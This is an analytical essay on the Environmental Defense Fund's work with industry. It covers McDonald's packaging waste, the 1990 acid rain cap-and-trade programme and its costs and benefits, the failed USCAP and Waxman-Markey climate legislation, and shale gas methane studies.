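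Without EDF's involvement, McDonald's would probably have begun recycling foam nationwide at the end of 1990. It would then have faced the problems Langert described, but on a larger scale, while more towns considered bans. The clamshell might have lasted another year or two, or longer if the promise of recycling had persuaded other local governments to vote against bans, as Hennepin County did. An endorsement from EDF would have made that more likely.

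Lipsett's account supports this view of EDF's role. He wrote that the decision became inevitable once McDonald's saw that it couldn't count on EDF for an excuse to keep its foam. He thought complaints from the public, and from EDF's own staff and board, had stiffened EDF's position, though he gave no direct evidence. If he was right, the outsiders had pressured both EDF and McDonald's. Either way, the campaign seems to be the main reason McDonald's dropped the clamshell, and EDF's refusal seems to be why it did so that November and switched to paper.

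### Who cut the waste behind the counter?

EDF estimated that nearly 80% of McDonald's waste came from its kitchens and supply system, where customers never saw it. The campaigners wanted companies to produce less waste of every kind, but they couldn't picket over packaging they didn't know about, such as meat boxes. EDF's staff could see what arrived in the storerooms and ask suppliers to change it.

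Keith Magnuson, McDonald's director of operations development, was "somewhere between surprised and shocked" at how much of its garbage the company could avoid, recycle or compost. Langert testified that the task force had found more opportunities than the company expected, according to a transcript on McSpotlight. Both men had reason to praise the project, but their surprise suggests that without it McDonald's would have missed some of these opportunities or found them years later.

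McDonald's would have made some of these cuts without EDF. By Langert's figures, thinner sandwich wraps and lighter cups, introduced in 1978 and 1983, together saved more than 12 million pounds of packaging a year, compared with an average of 30 million in EDF's decade. Langert also testified that he had been working to expand cardboard recycling before the switch from foam, and cardboard later provided most of the 30% cut. A year before the clamshell decision, Meadows urged her readers to congratulate McDonald's on its "behind-the-scenes garbage reduction". State governments in the Northeast were also pressing the company, through a council that asked it in 1990 to set voluntary goals for using less packaging.

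The best test of EDF's effect would be to compare waste per restaurant at McDonald's with that at Burger King or Wendy's during the 1990s. The figures EDF and McDonald's published don't include this comparison. It might also understate EDF's effect, because the task force's report was public and competitors could copy it. Prince said that Burger King had copied the report's reasoning onto its bags.

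## What the acid rain programme achieved and why

McDonald's had agreed to work with EDF on its waste, but most electric utilities did not want the acid rain law that EDF helped the White House design. The law's cap determined the size of the cut in pollution, while trading mainly affected its cost and where the remaining pollution came from.

### How the market worked

Title IV of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which set up the acid rain programme, aimed to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes the programme's two phases. The first ran from 1995 to 1999 and covered the 263 most polluting generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. The second began in 2000 and covered about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fuelled one in the continental United States.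 It capped their emissions at 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what power plants had emitted in 1980.

The EPA gave power companies almost all of the allowances for free. A unit's share depended mostly on how much fuel it had burned in 1985–87, so a plant that burned unusually dirty coal started with fewer allowances than it needed to cover its emissions. The EPA held back about 3% for a yearly auction and returned the proceeds to the companies. The auction gave new plants a place to buy allowances and established a public price.

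Companies could also bank allowances for later years, but they couldn't borrow from future years. Monitors on the smokestacks measured emissions continuously. At the end of each year, a company surrendered allowances to match its emissions and paid a fine of $2,000 for every ton it couldn't cover. An allowance rarely cost more than $200 before 2004 (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012, *The SO2 Allowance-Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990*). Buying allowances was therefore much cheaper than paying the fine, and almost every company had enough to cover its emissions.

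Suppose two plants each emit 10,000 tons a year, and the government wants to halve the total. The first plant can cut its emissions for $150 a ton by burning cleaner coal. For the second, cuts cost $600 a ton. If each has to cut 5,000 tons, the first spends $750,000 and the second $3 million, for a total of $3.75 million.

Under cap-and-trade, each plant receives 5,000 allowances. The first plant cuts all 10,000 tons of its emissions for $1.5 million and sells its allowances to the second, which keeps emitting 10,000 tons. Total emissions are 10,000 tons in both cases, but the cost of the cuts falls from $3.75 million to $1.5 million.

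The price of an allowance determines how the plants share the saving of $2.25 million. At $300, the second plant pays $1.5 million for allowances instead of $3 million for cleaner equipment, and the first recovers everything it spent. Any price between $150 and $600 leaves both better off than equal cuts would. But the saving depends on the gap between the plants' costs, and if both could cut for $300 a ton, they would have no reason to trade. Trading also means that all the remaining pollution comes from the second plant, which matters if more people live downwind of it.

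This kind of law can save money even if nobody trades. Suppose the older kind of rule would have made both plants install scrubbers at $600 a ton, so that equal cuts cost $6 million. Letting the first plant switch coal instead lowers the total to $3.75 million without any trading. *A New Standard of Performance* (Burtraw and Swift, 1996) therefore treats the programme as a performance standard, which limits pollution and leaves the method to the company, with trading as an added flexibility.

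### From an economist's book to a bill

John Dales proposed a market in pollution permits in a 1968 book, where he wrote that the idea would appeal to neither industry nor environmentalists, as Fialka recounts. Other economists took it up, and in 1972 David Montgomery proved mathematically that such a market could reach a pollution target at the lowest cost. The EPA tried small versions. The most successful saved about $250 million a year by letting refineries trade permits while they removed lead from gasoline.

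C. Boyden Gray, a lawyer for Vice President George H. W. Bush, was one of the officials who worked on the lead programme. He called Krupp on the day the Wall Street Journal published Krupp's 1986 article and invited him to lunch at the White House. The two stayed in touch, according to the University of Pittsburgh Institute of Politics.

Senator Wirth's partner in Project 88 was John Heinz, a Republican senator from Pennsylvania, where miners dug high-sulphur coal and stood to lose from any acid rain law. In June 1988 the two senators hired Robert Stavins, an economist who had once worked for EDF. By August he had a draft, with contributions from Dudek and others, that covered issues from greenhouse gases to hazardous waste. The senators wanted the presidential candidates to debate it, which did not happen. But Bush, who was courting suburban voters, had already promised to cut sulphur dioxide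 by "millions of tons", and after he won he needed a way to do it.

Krupp telephoned Gray, who was about to become White House counsel, and proposed emissions trading. Gray had EDF's staff start drafting legislation before Reagan left office. According to Smithsonian magazine, EDF and EPA staff later saw the White House's proposed wording and found that it had no cap. It limited only the rate of emissions, the pollution from each unit of fuel, and only at the dirtiest plants, so total pollution could still rise if plants burned more coal. Nancy Kete, who managed the acid rain programme at the EPA, realized that the two sides had been misunderstanding each other for months.

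EDF refused to support a bill without a cap, arguing that allowances would be worthless unless the law made them scarce. John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, was furious and thought a cap would shut the economy down, but Bush accepted it. The following year, when McDonald's wanted to recycle its foam boxes, EDF again threatened to withhold its public approval.

Bush also had to choose how much to cut. His advisers gave him options of six, eight and ten million tons and recommended eight. Their rough analysis suggested that costs would start to climb steeply between seven and eight million. Bush chose ten. William Reilly, who ran the EPA, thought Bush wanted to placate Canada, while others in the White House said that a double-digit number sounded better. The number came from the environmental groups that had spent the 1980s demanding a ten-million-ton cut and a limit on total emissions.

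Brian McLean, a career official at the EPA, supplied the last major part of the design. The agency's earlier experiments had bogged down because regulators kept having to intervene. McLean suggested that regulators stop intervening, measure every plant's emissions rigorously, and check at the end of the year that its allowances matched them. This took away much of his agency's power, and some of his colleagues had already decided which technology they wanted at each big plant in the Midwest.

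The groups that had asked for a ten-million-ton reduction criticized EDF. At a national meeting of the Clean Air Coalition, an alliance of environmental organizations, members debated a motion to censure it. Krupp says the complaints were that EDF had talked to a Republican White House and proposed a market. The chair of the Sierra Club objected that tradable permits created a right to pollute. Heinz answered that companies had always had that right and would now have to pay for it, although the law later gave them most of the allowances for free. Barry Commoner called EDF's approach "cynical and gutless". The coalition described Bush's bill as weak, but most groups eventually accepted its acid rain provisions because they contained the reduction the groups had wanted.

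### Who actually cooperated

People who worked on the bill describe opposition that is hard to reconcile with Fialka's statement that industry welcomed the idea. High-sulphur coal companies and the United Mine Workers fought the bill because they expected power plants to switch to cleaner coal from elsewhere. Electric utilities also opposed it, but they were slow to react and divided among themselves. Their trade association showed little concern at first because it doubted that any bill could pass.

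The utilities were no keener after the bill became law. John Henry, a friend of Gray's who had become an allowance broker, spent 18 months trying to persuade a utility to buy an allowance. He finally asked Gray whether the White House could order the Tennessee Valley Authority to buy one. The Authority, the federal agency Selznick had studied, made the first deal in May 1992 at $250 a ton. Some executives did become more interested in the market. One told Krupp shortly after the law passed that he suddenly had two dozen proposals for cutting emissions. Fialka's description fits the period after the law passed better than the fight over the bill.

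The businesses that helped were those that expected to gain. Robert Grady, one of Bush's negotiators, described a coalition of low-sulphur coal producers in the East and West, western states whose plants were already fairly clean, northeastern states that suffered from acid rain, and people who wanted less intrusive regulation. Earlier bills had failed partly because they would have made western utilities or their customers share the cost of cleaning up the Midwest.

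The programme did much more for the utilities that stood to lose from it than for the miners. Midwestern utilities got free allowances, which persuaded them to accept the programme, if not to support it. The states with the dirtiest plants got extra allowances, as did companies that installed scrubbers and could keep burning local coal. One forecast for the EPA put the job losses in northern Appalachia at between 7,000 and 20,000 by 2010. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed paying displaced miners half their salary and benefits for three years, at a cost of about half a billion dollars. The White House lobbied against his amendment, and it narrowly failed.

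Congress promised about 10% more allowances than the cap permitted. Joseph Goffman had by then left EDF for the staff of the Senate environment committee, where he helped insert a clause that cut everyone's share proportionally if the total exceeded the cap. The bargaining therefore moved money between companies without adding pollution. Goffman seems to have kept EDF's goals when he moved, although critics of partnerships worry about people who change sides. The House passed its version of the bill by 401 votes to 21, and the Senate passed its own by 89 to 11. Both chambers approved the combined text by similar margins.

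### What the cap did

Power plants emitted 15.9 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1990 and 10.2 million in 2004, a fall of 36%, even though they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Emissions reached the target of 8.95 million tons in 2007 and fell to 5.1 million by 2010. Chan, Stavins and colleagues attribute the last part of that decline to a stricter rule that the EPA issued in 2005, so the 1990 law did not cause all of it.

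In the first phase, companies cut emissions more than the law required and banked the spare allowances, 7.4 million of them between 1995 and 1997. *US Program to Cut Acid Rain has Helped the Planet*, a press release from EDF (then called Environmental Defense), reported 30% less pollution than the law allowed. But each banked allowance permitted a ton of pollution later. Emissions in 2001 were 10.6 million tons, well above the nominal cap, because companies were using their banked allowances. Banking gave people cleaner air sooner, but it didn't by itself reduce total emissions over the life of the programme.

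Some of the decline would have happened without the law. Congress had deregulated the railways in 1976 and 1980, and the cost of shipping coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. That coal was cheap to mine and low in sulphur, so many plants switched to it to save money. Emissions from the units in the first phase fell from 9.3 million tons in 1985 to 7.5 million in 1993, two years before the programme started. Their limit for 1995 was 6.9 million, so they had already made three-quarters of the required cut.

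But once the programme began, companies cut emissions far below that limit. Schmalensee and Stavins credit the railways with about a third of the reductions in the early years and the programme with the rest.

Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates that put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, against annual costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. More than 95% of the benefit comes from human health. Sulphur dioxide turns into fine particles that people breathe in, and fewer particles means fewer early deaths. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did the right thing for the wrong reason, since it had set out to save lakes and forests.

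Congress had heard before it voted that the acid rain programme might have health benefits, so calling them completely unanticipated is an overstatement. George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader, told his colleagues in October 1990 that sulphates might be causing as many as 50,000 premature deaths a year. The evidence became much stronger over the following decade. These benefits come from removing the sulphur, so a conventional rule that removed as much from the same places would have produced them too.

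The lakes did much worse. Fourteen years after the law passed, 41% of lakes in the Adirondack mountains of New York and nearly 15% of those in New England were still acidic. Decades of acid rain had washed calcium and other minerals out of the soil, and rock replaces them slowly. A bigger cut might have helped. In 1982 a scientist told the Senate that protecting the worst-hit areas could require cutting the acid reaching them by about 75%. Still, a small ecological gain can be worth a lot of money. One study found that the recovery of the Adirondacks alone would justify the cost of the whole programme.

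### What trading saved

The estimated cost of the acid rain programme fell during the 1990s largely because low-sulphur coal became cheaper to deliver, which would have lowered the cost of other flexible rules as well. In 1990 the EPA expected the programme to cost $6.1 billion a year by 2010. By 1998 the industry's research institute had lowered the estimate to $1.7 billion, and the think tank Resources for the Future put it at $1.1 billion. This drop is the best-known evidence for trading, but it is weak evidence because the EPA's forecast had already assumed that companies would trade.

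A better method is to compare the programme with a different rule that would have cut emissions by the same amount. Studies that do this find savings of between 15% and 90%. The range is wide because researchers chose different rules and years for the comparison. Savings look larger against a rule that every plant must install a scrubber, because that rule is expensive. In the earlier example, trading saves 75% compared with that rule but 60% compared with a standard that lets each plant choose its method, so part of the 75% comes from that choice rather than from trading.

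The lower end of that range may still be too high for the first two years. One study estimated that compliance in 1995 and 1996 cost slightly more than it would have under a uniform standard. Utilities were new to the market, and some didn't know whether state regulators would let them charge customers for the allowances they bought.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, were the first to use actual compliance data to estimate the savings from trading once the programme was fully running. They studied 761 older coal-fired units in 2002, and used the coal each unit bought and whether it had a scrubber to predict what it would have done under a uniform standard with the same total emissions. Trading saved about $200 million that year, in 1995 dollars. Two earlier studies had predicted annual savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion for the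 second phase.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues regard $200 million as a lower bound. The units emitted 40% more in 2002 than their allowances for that year would have covered, so the comparison used a lax standard, and trading saves less when there is less to cut. A study of a single year also leaves out what companies gained by banking allowances. Even so, the estimated saving is far below what economists had promised.

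### Curtis Moore's attack

Curtis Moore, Republican counsel to the Senate's environment committee until 1989, argued in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments* (April 2004) that if any part of the programme saved money it was the cap, because a small reduction costs less than a large one. At the time, President George W. Bush wanted to replace other parts of the Clean Air Act with trading, and Moore thought the acid rain programme's reputation was helping to win support for a bad idea.

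His best statistic is that trades between separate companies covered only about 2% of emissions. The EPA had counted 81.5 million allowances traded in the first phase, but most had moved between plants in the same corporate group. That is a fair objection to the idea that rivals traded heavily with each other. But a company that moves allowances between its own plants still cuts pollution where it is cheapest to do so. If one company owned both plants in the example, it would save the same $2.25 million.

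Moore also denied that the programme had been unexpectedly cheap. In 1987 a consulting firm had studied a similar bill and forecast a cost of $190 to $430 per ton. A later estimate for the actual programme was $284. He was right that admirers had picked the higher forecasts to compare with. However, the 1987 bill would have let companies trade among their own plants, which he found was the most common kind of trading. Because the forecast already included this trading, comparing it with the actual cost can't show that trading made no difference.

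He was more persuasive when he argued that trading suits modest targets. If the two plants had to cut their emissions by 90% instead of half, equal cuts would cost $6.75 million. With trading, the plant with cheaper cuts would eliminate all its emissions, but the other would still have to cut 8,000 tons, for a total of $6.3 million. The saving drops from 60% to 7%. Trading would therefore probably save less and less as a successful programme tightened its cap.

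Moore's other main complaint was that the programme held back innovation, because a market in sulphur dioxide pays companies to remove only that pollutant. He thought it had slowed the development of coal gasification, which turns coal into gas before burning it and can remove several pollutants at once. Of the 300,000 bonus allowances Congress had set aside for energy conservation and renewable power, utilities had received only 47,493 by November 2002. Defenders point out that scrubbers became cheaper and more effective, and that operators at some plants learned to burn blends with up to 40% low-sulphur coal in boilers that engineers had thought could take very little. Moore knew about the blending, but his underlying objection was to the goal Congress had chosen, and he gave blending little credit because it made compliance cheaper without making the air any cleaner than the cap required.

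### Where the pollution went

A national cap limits total emissions but lets the market determine where they occur. Moore cited a study by the consulting firm Abt Associates which found that 252 of 600 power plants, or 42%, had increased their emissions between 1990 and 2001. The study doesn't support his claim that trading caused thousands of deaths, because its estimate of 4,800 to 5,600 premature deaths covered all the emissions from 41 plants in 2001, including those they would have produced without trading. A plant's emissions could also have risen simply because it was generating more electricity.

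Chan, Stavins and colleagues report that the programme created no significant "hot spots", places where pollution became dangerously concentrated. The biggest polluters could usually reduce emissions most cheaply, so they made the largest cuts, and local air quality rules still applied. One study found that minority groups gained more from the programme, relative to its cost, than the average American, probably because many lived in cities. It also found that people on low incomes gained slightly less than richer people.

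Trading allowances can move pollution to more populated areas without creating a hot spot. Chan, Chupp and colleagues compared what the programme's units emitted in 2002 with what they would have emitted if each had kept to its own allowances, including any it had banked. They found that trading had raised the damage to health by $2.1 billion, or about 1.8%. Plants in thinly populated parts of the West had sold or transferred allowances to plants in the Midwest and East, where many more people breathed the pollution.

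Chan, Chupp and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million saving from the $2.1 billion and concluding that trading did more harm than good, because the two figures cover different sets of plants and compare trading with different alternatives. The saving is relative to a uniform standard for the 761 units, and compared with that standard trading reduced health damage slightly, by $170 million. But that standard would have let the units emit as much in total as they really did, including tons they had covered with allowances from elsewhere, so the comparison leaves out the movement from west to east that did the harm.

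Title IV treated every ton alike, but economists have proposed that the government require more allowances for a ton that does more damage. If a ton from the second plant in the example harmed twice as many people, that plant would have to surrender two allowances for it, and buying them would often cost more than cleaning up.

### What EDF's access changed

Several former Bush officials told a Harvard workshop in 2011 that Congress would not have accepted trading if EDF had not vouched for it. Chan, Stavins and colleagues also think that neither Bush nor Congress would have supported a cut of ten million tons without trading. They were best placed to know, but they were looking back on a success they had shared in. Krupp took part in the workshop, and Stavins had directed Project 88.

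Some kind of acid rain law was probably coming anyway. Bush had promised one. In November 1988 Senate Democrats replaced Byrd as majority leader with Mitchell, whose state of Maine suffered badly from acid rain. Environmental groups had questioned the candidates about acid rain wherever they campaigned, and had joined northeastern states in suing the federal government. EDF offered the White House a way to respond to this pressure, which others had largely created.

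Without EDF, the most likely result was a conventional law with a smaller target, or another year or two of argument. Cost was the main obstacle. An analysis for the EPA in March 1989 estimated that cutting nine million tons by conventional rules would cost $6–7 billion a year, and that even limited trading would reduce this to $3.3 billion, which was much easier for a Republican president to defend. The forecasts were too high, but they were the ones politicians had at the time, so trading may have helped the environment most by making a bigger cut look affordable.

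EDF's insistence on a cap probably mattered more than its enthusiasm for trading. Coal-fired generation grew by a quarter between 1990 and 2004, so a limit on emission rates that would have produced 8.95 million tons in 1990 would have allowed about 11.2 million by 2004. If the bill had left out the cap, others might have restored it later, since the EPA's staff and the rest of the environmental movement wanted one. But EDF was involved while the White House was writing the bill, and it was willing to withdraw.

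The acid rain programme is a poor example of co-optation. EDF upset its allies and accepted free allowances for polluters. In return, it obtained the reduction those allies had demanded for years, in a law that bound every large power plant.

### How the market collapsed

Title IV's main weakness was that it gave the EPA no authority to adjust the cap. By the late 1990s the evidence on fine particles showed that a much lower cap would be worth the cost. President George W. Bush asked Congress to tighten the cap in 2002, but his bill died in committee in March 2005. That May the EPA tried to tighten it by regulation. Its Clean Air Interstate Rule would have made plants in much of the East surrender three allowances for each ton emitted instead of one.

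Companies could use banked allowances under the new rule, so the price rose sharply. The average in the EPA's auction went from $273 in 2004 to $703 in 2005, and the market price passed $1,200 later that year. Hurricanes and damaged railway tracks also pushed the price up by disrupting supplies of gas and low-sulphur coal. Prices then fell almost as fast, as traders began to doubt that the rule would survive.

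North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued over the EPA's Clean Air Interstate Rule in 2006. The Clean Air Act obliges each state to stop its pollution from spoiling its neighbours' air, and the states argued that a plant couldn't meet that duty by buying allowances from far away. On 11 July 2008 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed and struck down the rule. The price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. In December the court let the rule stand until the EPA could replace it, but the replacement could not allow unrestricted trading between states.

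The replacement, completed by the EPA in 2011, set a limit for each state and restricted trading across state lines. Companies could not use the old allowances to meet these limits. The old allowances sold for 56 cents each at the EPA's 2012 auction, and those for use seven years later sold for 12 cents.

The air kept getting cleaner as the allowance market collapsed, because the newer rules were stricter than the old cap. Title IV was still in force in 2025, and power plants still had to hold an allowance for every ton they emitted. But the cap of 8.95 million tons no longer limited their emissions, which had been far below it for well over a decade.

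## Whether the approach worked for climate change

After the acid rain law, EDF spent two decades trying to get a similar law for carbon dioxide, the main cause of global warming. This was a much larger task because sulphur dioxide came mostly from power plants, while carbon dioxide comes from burning any coal, oil or gas, so a cap would also affect refineries, factories, cars and home heating. EDF again recruited partners in industry, this time before there was a bill.

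### The bargain with industry

*The Too Polite Revolution*, by the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013), traces the plan to conversations in 2004 between Krupp, Jonathan Lash of the World Resources Institute and Jeffrey Immelt, the head of General Electric. Immelt expected tougher limits on emissions, and his company was the country's largest maker of wind turbines. In January 2007 they launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which called on Congress to cap greenhouse gases. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including EDF, the Natural Resources Defense Council, three other environmental groups, carmakers, oil companies, chemical firms and electric utilities.

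Most of the companies joined because they expected a law and wanted to help write it. Michael Parr of DuPont said, "You're either at the table or on the menu." They became keener in April 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covered greenhouse gases, which meant the EPA could regulate their emissions without waiting for Congress. On the same day, EDF won a separate Supreme Court case against Duke Energy over pollution from the utility's coal plants, even though the two were partners in USCAP.

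The members' staff met for thousands of hours at a mediation firm in Washington, and every decision needed everyone's consent. USCAP published the result, *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009), five days before Barack Obama became president.

The companies accepted a compulsory limit on most of the economy's emissions that would cut them to 20% of their 2005 level by 2050. They also accepted a minimum price of about $10 a ton for allowances the government auctioned, so that polluting could never become almost free.

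The environmental groups gave up most on the targets for the early years. They had wanted emissions in 2020 to be 25–40% below the 1990 level, the range that the UN's climate panel gave for rich countries. The blueprint called for 14–20% below the 2005 level. Because emissions had grown by nearly 20% between 1990 and 2005, this was between 4% below and 3% above the 1990 level.

They also accepted a great many offsets, which are credits for cuts made outside the cap, for example by protecting a forest abroad. A company can use an offset in place of an allowance. The blueprint let companies use 2 billion tons of offsets a year at first and up to 3 billion later. The United States was emitting about 7 billion tons a year, so the cut planned for 2020 came to between 1 and 1.4 billion. If companies had found enough offsets to buy, they could have met the target without reducing their own emissions.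 ThinkProgress' *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan* attacked the blueprint on both points. USCAP answered that offsets kept the cost down, and that with fewer of them the same spending would achieve a weaker target.

Finally, the groups agreed that companies should get many of their allowances for free at first. As with acid rain, this affected who got the money but not the cap. Some of the money would have gone to households, because USCAP suggested giving about 40% of the allowances to local electricity and gas distributors, which would have to pass the value on to their customers.

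The National Wildlife Federation left USCAP before the blueprint came out because it wanted something stronger. Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity told Bartosiewicz and Miley that environmentalists should negotiate after they have beaten industry back, and that these companies "weren't threatened". The companies did face some threat, since the Supreme Court had just given the EPA power over them, but it was weak while George W. Bush was president, and the groups did little to strengthen it.

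*Naming the Problem*, by the political scientist Skocpol (2013), makes a better criticism. A company could bargain for favourable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against any bill. Many USCAP members belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers or the US Chamber of Commerce, which all opposed climate legislation. The environmental groups could not do the same, because the coalition would fall apart if they campaigned for a tougher bill than the one they had agreed to, and Krupp had built his career on deals of this kind.

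### From the blueprint to the bill

Krupp took the blueprint to Henry Waxman, the California Democrat whose committee would write the House bill. Waxman told him to push for deeper emissions cuts. Krupp replied that the companies would be flexible about the cuts if they got free allowances, and Waxman was surprised to hear an industry argument from an environmentalist. The story comes from a book by Eric Pooley, a journalist who admired USCAP's leaders and later worked for EDF, so he had no reason to make Krupp look bad.

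The bill that Waxman wrote with Edward Markey of Massachusetts stayed close to the blueprint.

| | Obama's 2008 campaign | USCAP blueprint | Waxman-Markey bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2020 | Back to the 1990 level | 14–20% below 2005 | 17% below 2005 |
| Emissions in 2050 | 80% cut | 80% below 2005 | 83% below 2005 |
| Allowances | All auctioned | Many free at first | 85% free |

The bill's 2020 target of 17% below 2005 emissions was roughly the return to 1990 levels that Obama had campaigned on. Industry's main gains were the offsets and the free allowances. Waxman agreed on the allowances with one industry after another, and the bill grew to more than 1,400 pages. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had given the first draft qualified praise, but they opposed the version that left Waxman's committee.

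On 26 June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans voting for it and 44 Democrats against. It was the first time either chamber had approved a cap on emissions from the whole economy. Caterpillar, a USCAP member, had withdrawn its support that day, and ConocoPhillips, also a member, had opposed the bill because it wanted more allowances for oil refiners.

In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Opponents called the bill "cap and tax" and said it would cost a household up to $3,100 a year, a figure Democrats disputed. That summer, members of the Tea Party, a new conservative protest movement, shouted down representatives who had voted for it. Republicans boycotted the committee vote on the first Senate bill. John Kerry, a Democrat, then worked on another bill with Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican.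 They offered more nuclear power and offshore drilling in return for a cap on emissions.

BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP in February 2010. BP's oil spill that April made it hard to offer more offshore drilling as a concession. Graham, the only Republican who had joined the effort, dropped out the same month after the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, announced that immigration would come first. The Democrats gave up on the bill on 22 July.

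### Why the bill died

Many of the environmentalists who worked on the bill blame the recession for its failure. Unemployment was already 7.2% when Obama took office, and USCAP's corporate members lost enthusiasm as their profits fell. The recession did make the vote harder, but Skocpol points out that the House passed the bill during the recession, and that Congress passed an equally complicated health care law in March 2010.

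The Senate's 60-vote rule did more damage. Forty-eight senators voted in 2008 to end debate on an earlier cap-and-trade bill, and its supporters said at least six absent colleagues would have joined them. That would have made 54, a majority but short of the 60 needed. Since a senator may vote to end debate and still oppose the bill, 54 probably overstates the bill's support. Even so, it gives some support to Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, which argues that the later bill would have passed without the 60-vote rule, and that everyone would then be praising USCAP's strategy.

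One way around the rule was reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures with a simple majority. Democrats used it to complete the health law. According to Pooley's book, Reid told Krupp and Duke Energy's chief executive in March 2009 that he might use it for the climate bill, and they talked him out of it. The chairman of the Senate's budget committee also opposed the idea, so it might have failed anyway. But if Pooley is right, EDF helped rule out one of the few ways to pass the bill without Republican votes.

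Schmalensee and Stavins mostly emphasize the growing divide between the parties. In 1990, 87% of House Republicans voted for the Clean Air Act Amendments, but in 2009 only 4% voted for the Waxman-Markey climate bill. In a VoxEU article, they note the irony that Republican administrations had championed cap-and-trade when liberals were calling it a licence to pollute. They attribute the divide to safe districts, the cost of campaigns, and primary elections, in which the most committed voters have the most influence.

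The timing of the parties' split over the environment supports them. Skocpol found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans in Congress on the League of Conservation Voters' scores for environmental votes was 29 points in 1990, 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Most of the change came before USCAP, the recession and the Tea Party, and before Republican voters' views had shifted nearly as much. Skocpol thinks industry lobbying and conservative think tanks, which were behind most of the books disputing environmental science, pulled Republican politicians away from their own voters.

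The central assumption of EDF's strategy was that companies could bring Republicans with them, and the outcome undermines it. General Electric, DuPont and some of the largest utilities and oil companies supported a cap, but the bill won eight Republican votes in the House and none in the Senate. Bartosiewicz and Miley give some of the reasons. Parr told them that the companies lobbied separately and that by the end he could no longer work out what the bill would cost DuPont. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, later complained that the environmental groups had promised the president five Republican senators and couldn't produce them.

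It is harder to show that a different coalition would have won. For evidence, Skocpol compares the climate campaign with Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups that spent $47 million campaigning for the health law. The network started organizing in 2008, lobbied in nearly every Democratic district, and dropped its favourite demand at the end so that a law would pass. The climate campaign had more money but spent much of it on television advertising. Its main field operation, with about 200 organizers, began only after the House had voted. In May 2009, 24% of Americans could say that cap-and-trade had to do with the environment.

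The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the health bill didn't need any Republican votes. All 60 senators in the Democratic caucus voted for it on 24 December 2009. Less than a month later the party lost its sixtieth seat in a special election in Massachusetts, but with the bill already through the Senate, local groups could press House Democrats to pass it. The climate bill still had to pass the Senate, where its supporters had to win over Republicans as well as Democrats from coal states. A bigger grassroots campaign might have moved a few of them, but the health campaign doesn't show that it would have.

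A rival climate bill provides another imperfect test. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed auctioning every allowance and paying most of the proceeds to the public, an average of $1,100 a year for a family of four. Their bill was 39 pages long, and three-quarters of Americans liked the idea in a poll. It had also failed by the spring of 2010. That counts against the view that corporate giveaways caused the climate effort to fail, though EDF and its allies had done their best to stop the bill from becoming a competitor. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which commissioned Bartosiewicz and Miley's report, had supported this alternative, but it let the two journalists write what they liked.

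Polarization and the 60-vote rule explain the defeat better than anything EDF did. But EDF chose a plan that needed Republican senators, even though the change in their party had been visible for a decade. In 1990, EDF also had a president who wanted the bill and whose staff drafted it, while Obama left the drafting to Congress and waited to see whether the votes were there.

### Shale gas and the methane studies

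EDF's next big climate project with industry concerned natural gas. Fracking, which breaks up shale rock with high-pressure fluid, had made gas cheap enough to replace coal in many power plants. Burning gas produces about half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal. But natural gas is mostly methane, which traps around 80 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide over 20 years. In 2012, nobody knew how much gas leaked before reaching power plants. EDF scientists calculated that year that a new gas plant was better for the climate than a coal plant from the start only if less than about 3% of the gas leaked.

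In March 2013 EDF and four other environmental organizations set up the Center for Sustainable Shale Development in Pittsburgh with Chevron, Shell, Consol and EQT. The center would certify gas drillers in the Appalachian region that met 15 standards for protecting air and water. These standards went beyond what companies were already doing. "None of us out there can do all 15 standards right now," an EQT executive said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Center created to set Pa. shale drilling standards* (2013). But the standards were voluntary, and the law firm Reed Smith (2013) told its clients that they created no new requirements, though state regulators might borrow from them.

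Opponents of fracking thought EDF was helping an unpopular industry look responsible. *Anatomy of an Industry Front Group* said the Center for Sustainable Shale Development had "the hallmarks of a greenwash campaign" and pointed out that its press contact also worked for energy companies. The center's funding is a more serious problem. By its own account, it was funded by foundations and by the participating energy companies, which would be applying for its certificates. EDF took no money from those companies, but it lent its name to an organization that did.

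Water Technology's *Diverse stakeholders align to establish shale development certification standards* reported that Krupp called the center promising but said it could not guarantee neighbours protection with so many companies drilling. There is also little sign that the center saved fracking from stricter laws. New York, one of the states the center was meant for, announced a ban on fracking in December 2014. Drilling continued in Pennsylvania, but it had been under way there for years before the center opened.

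The measurement studies that EDF organized with universities and dozens of companies between 2012 and 2018 mattered more. For the first, nine gas producers helped pay for a University of Texas team to measure how much gas was escaping at 190 of their sites. The team found a loss of only about 0.4%. Critics objected that companies willing to let researchers in were probably cleaner than the rest, and one engineer argued that a faulty instrument had missed some of the largest leaks.

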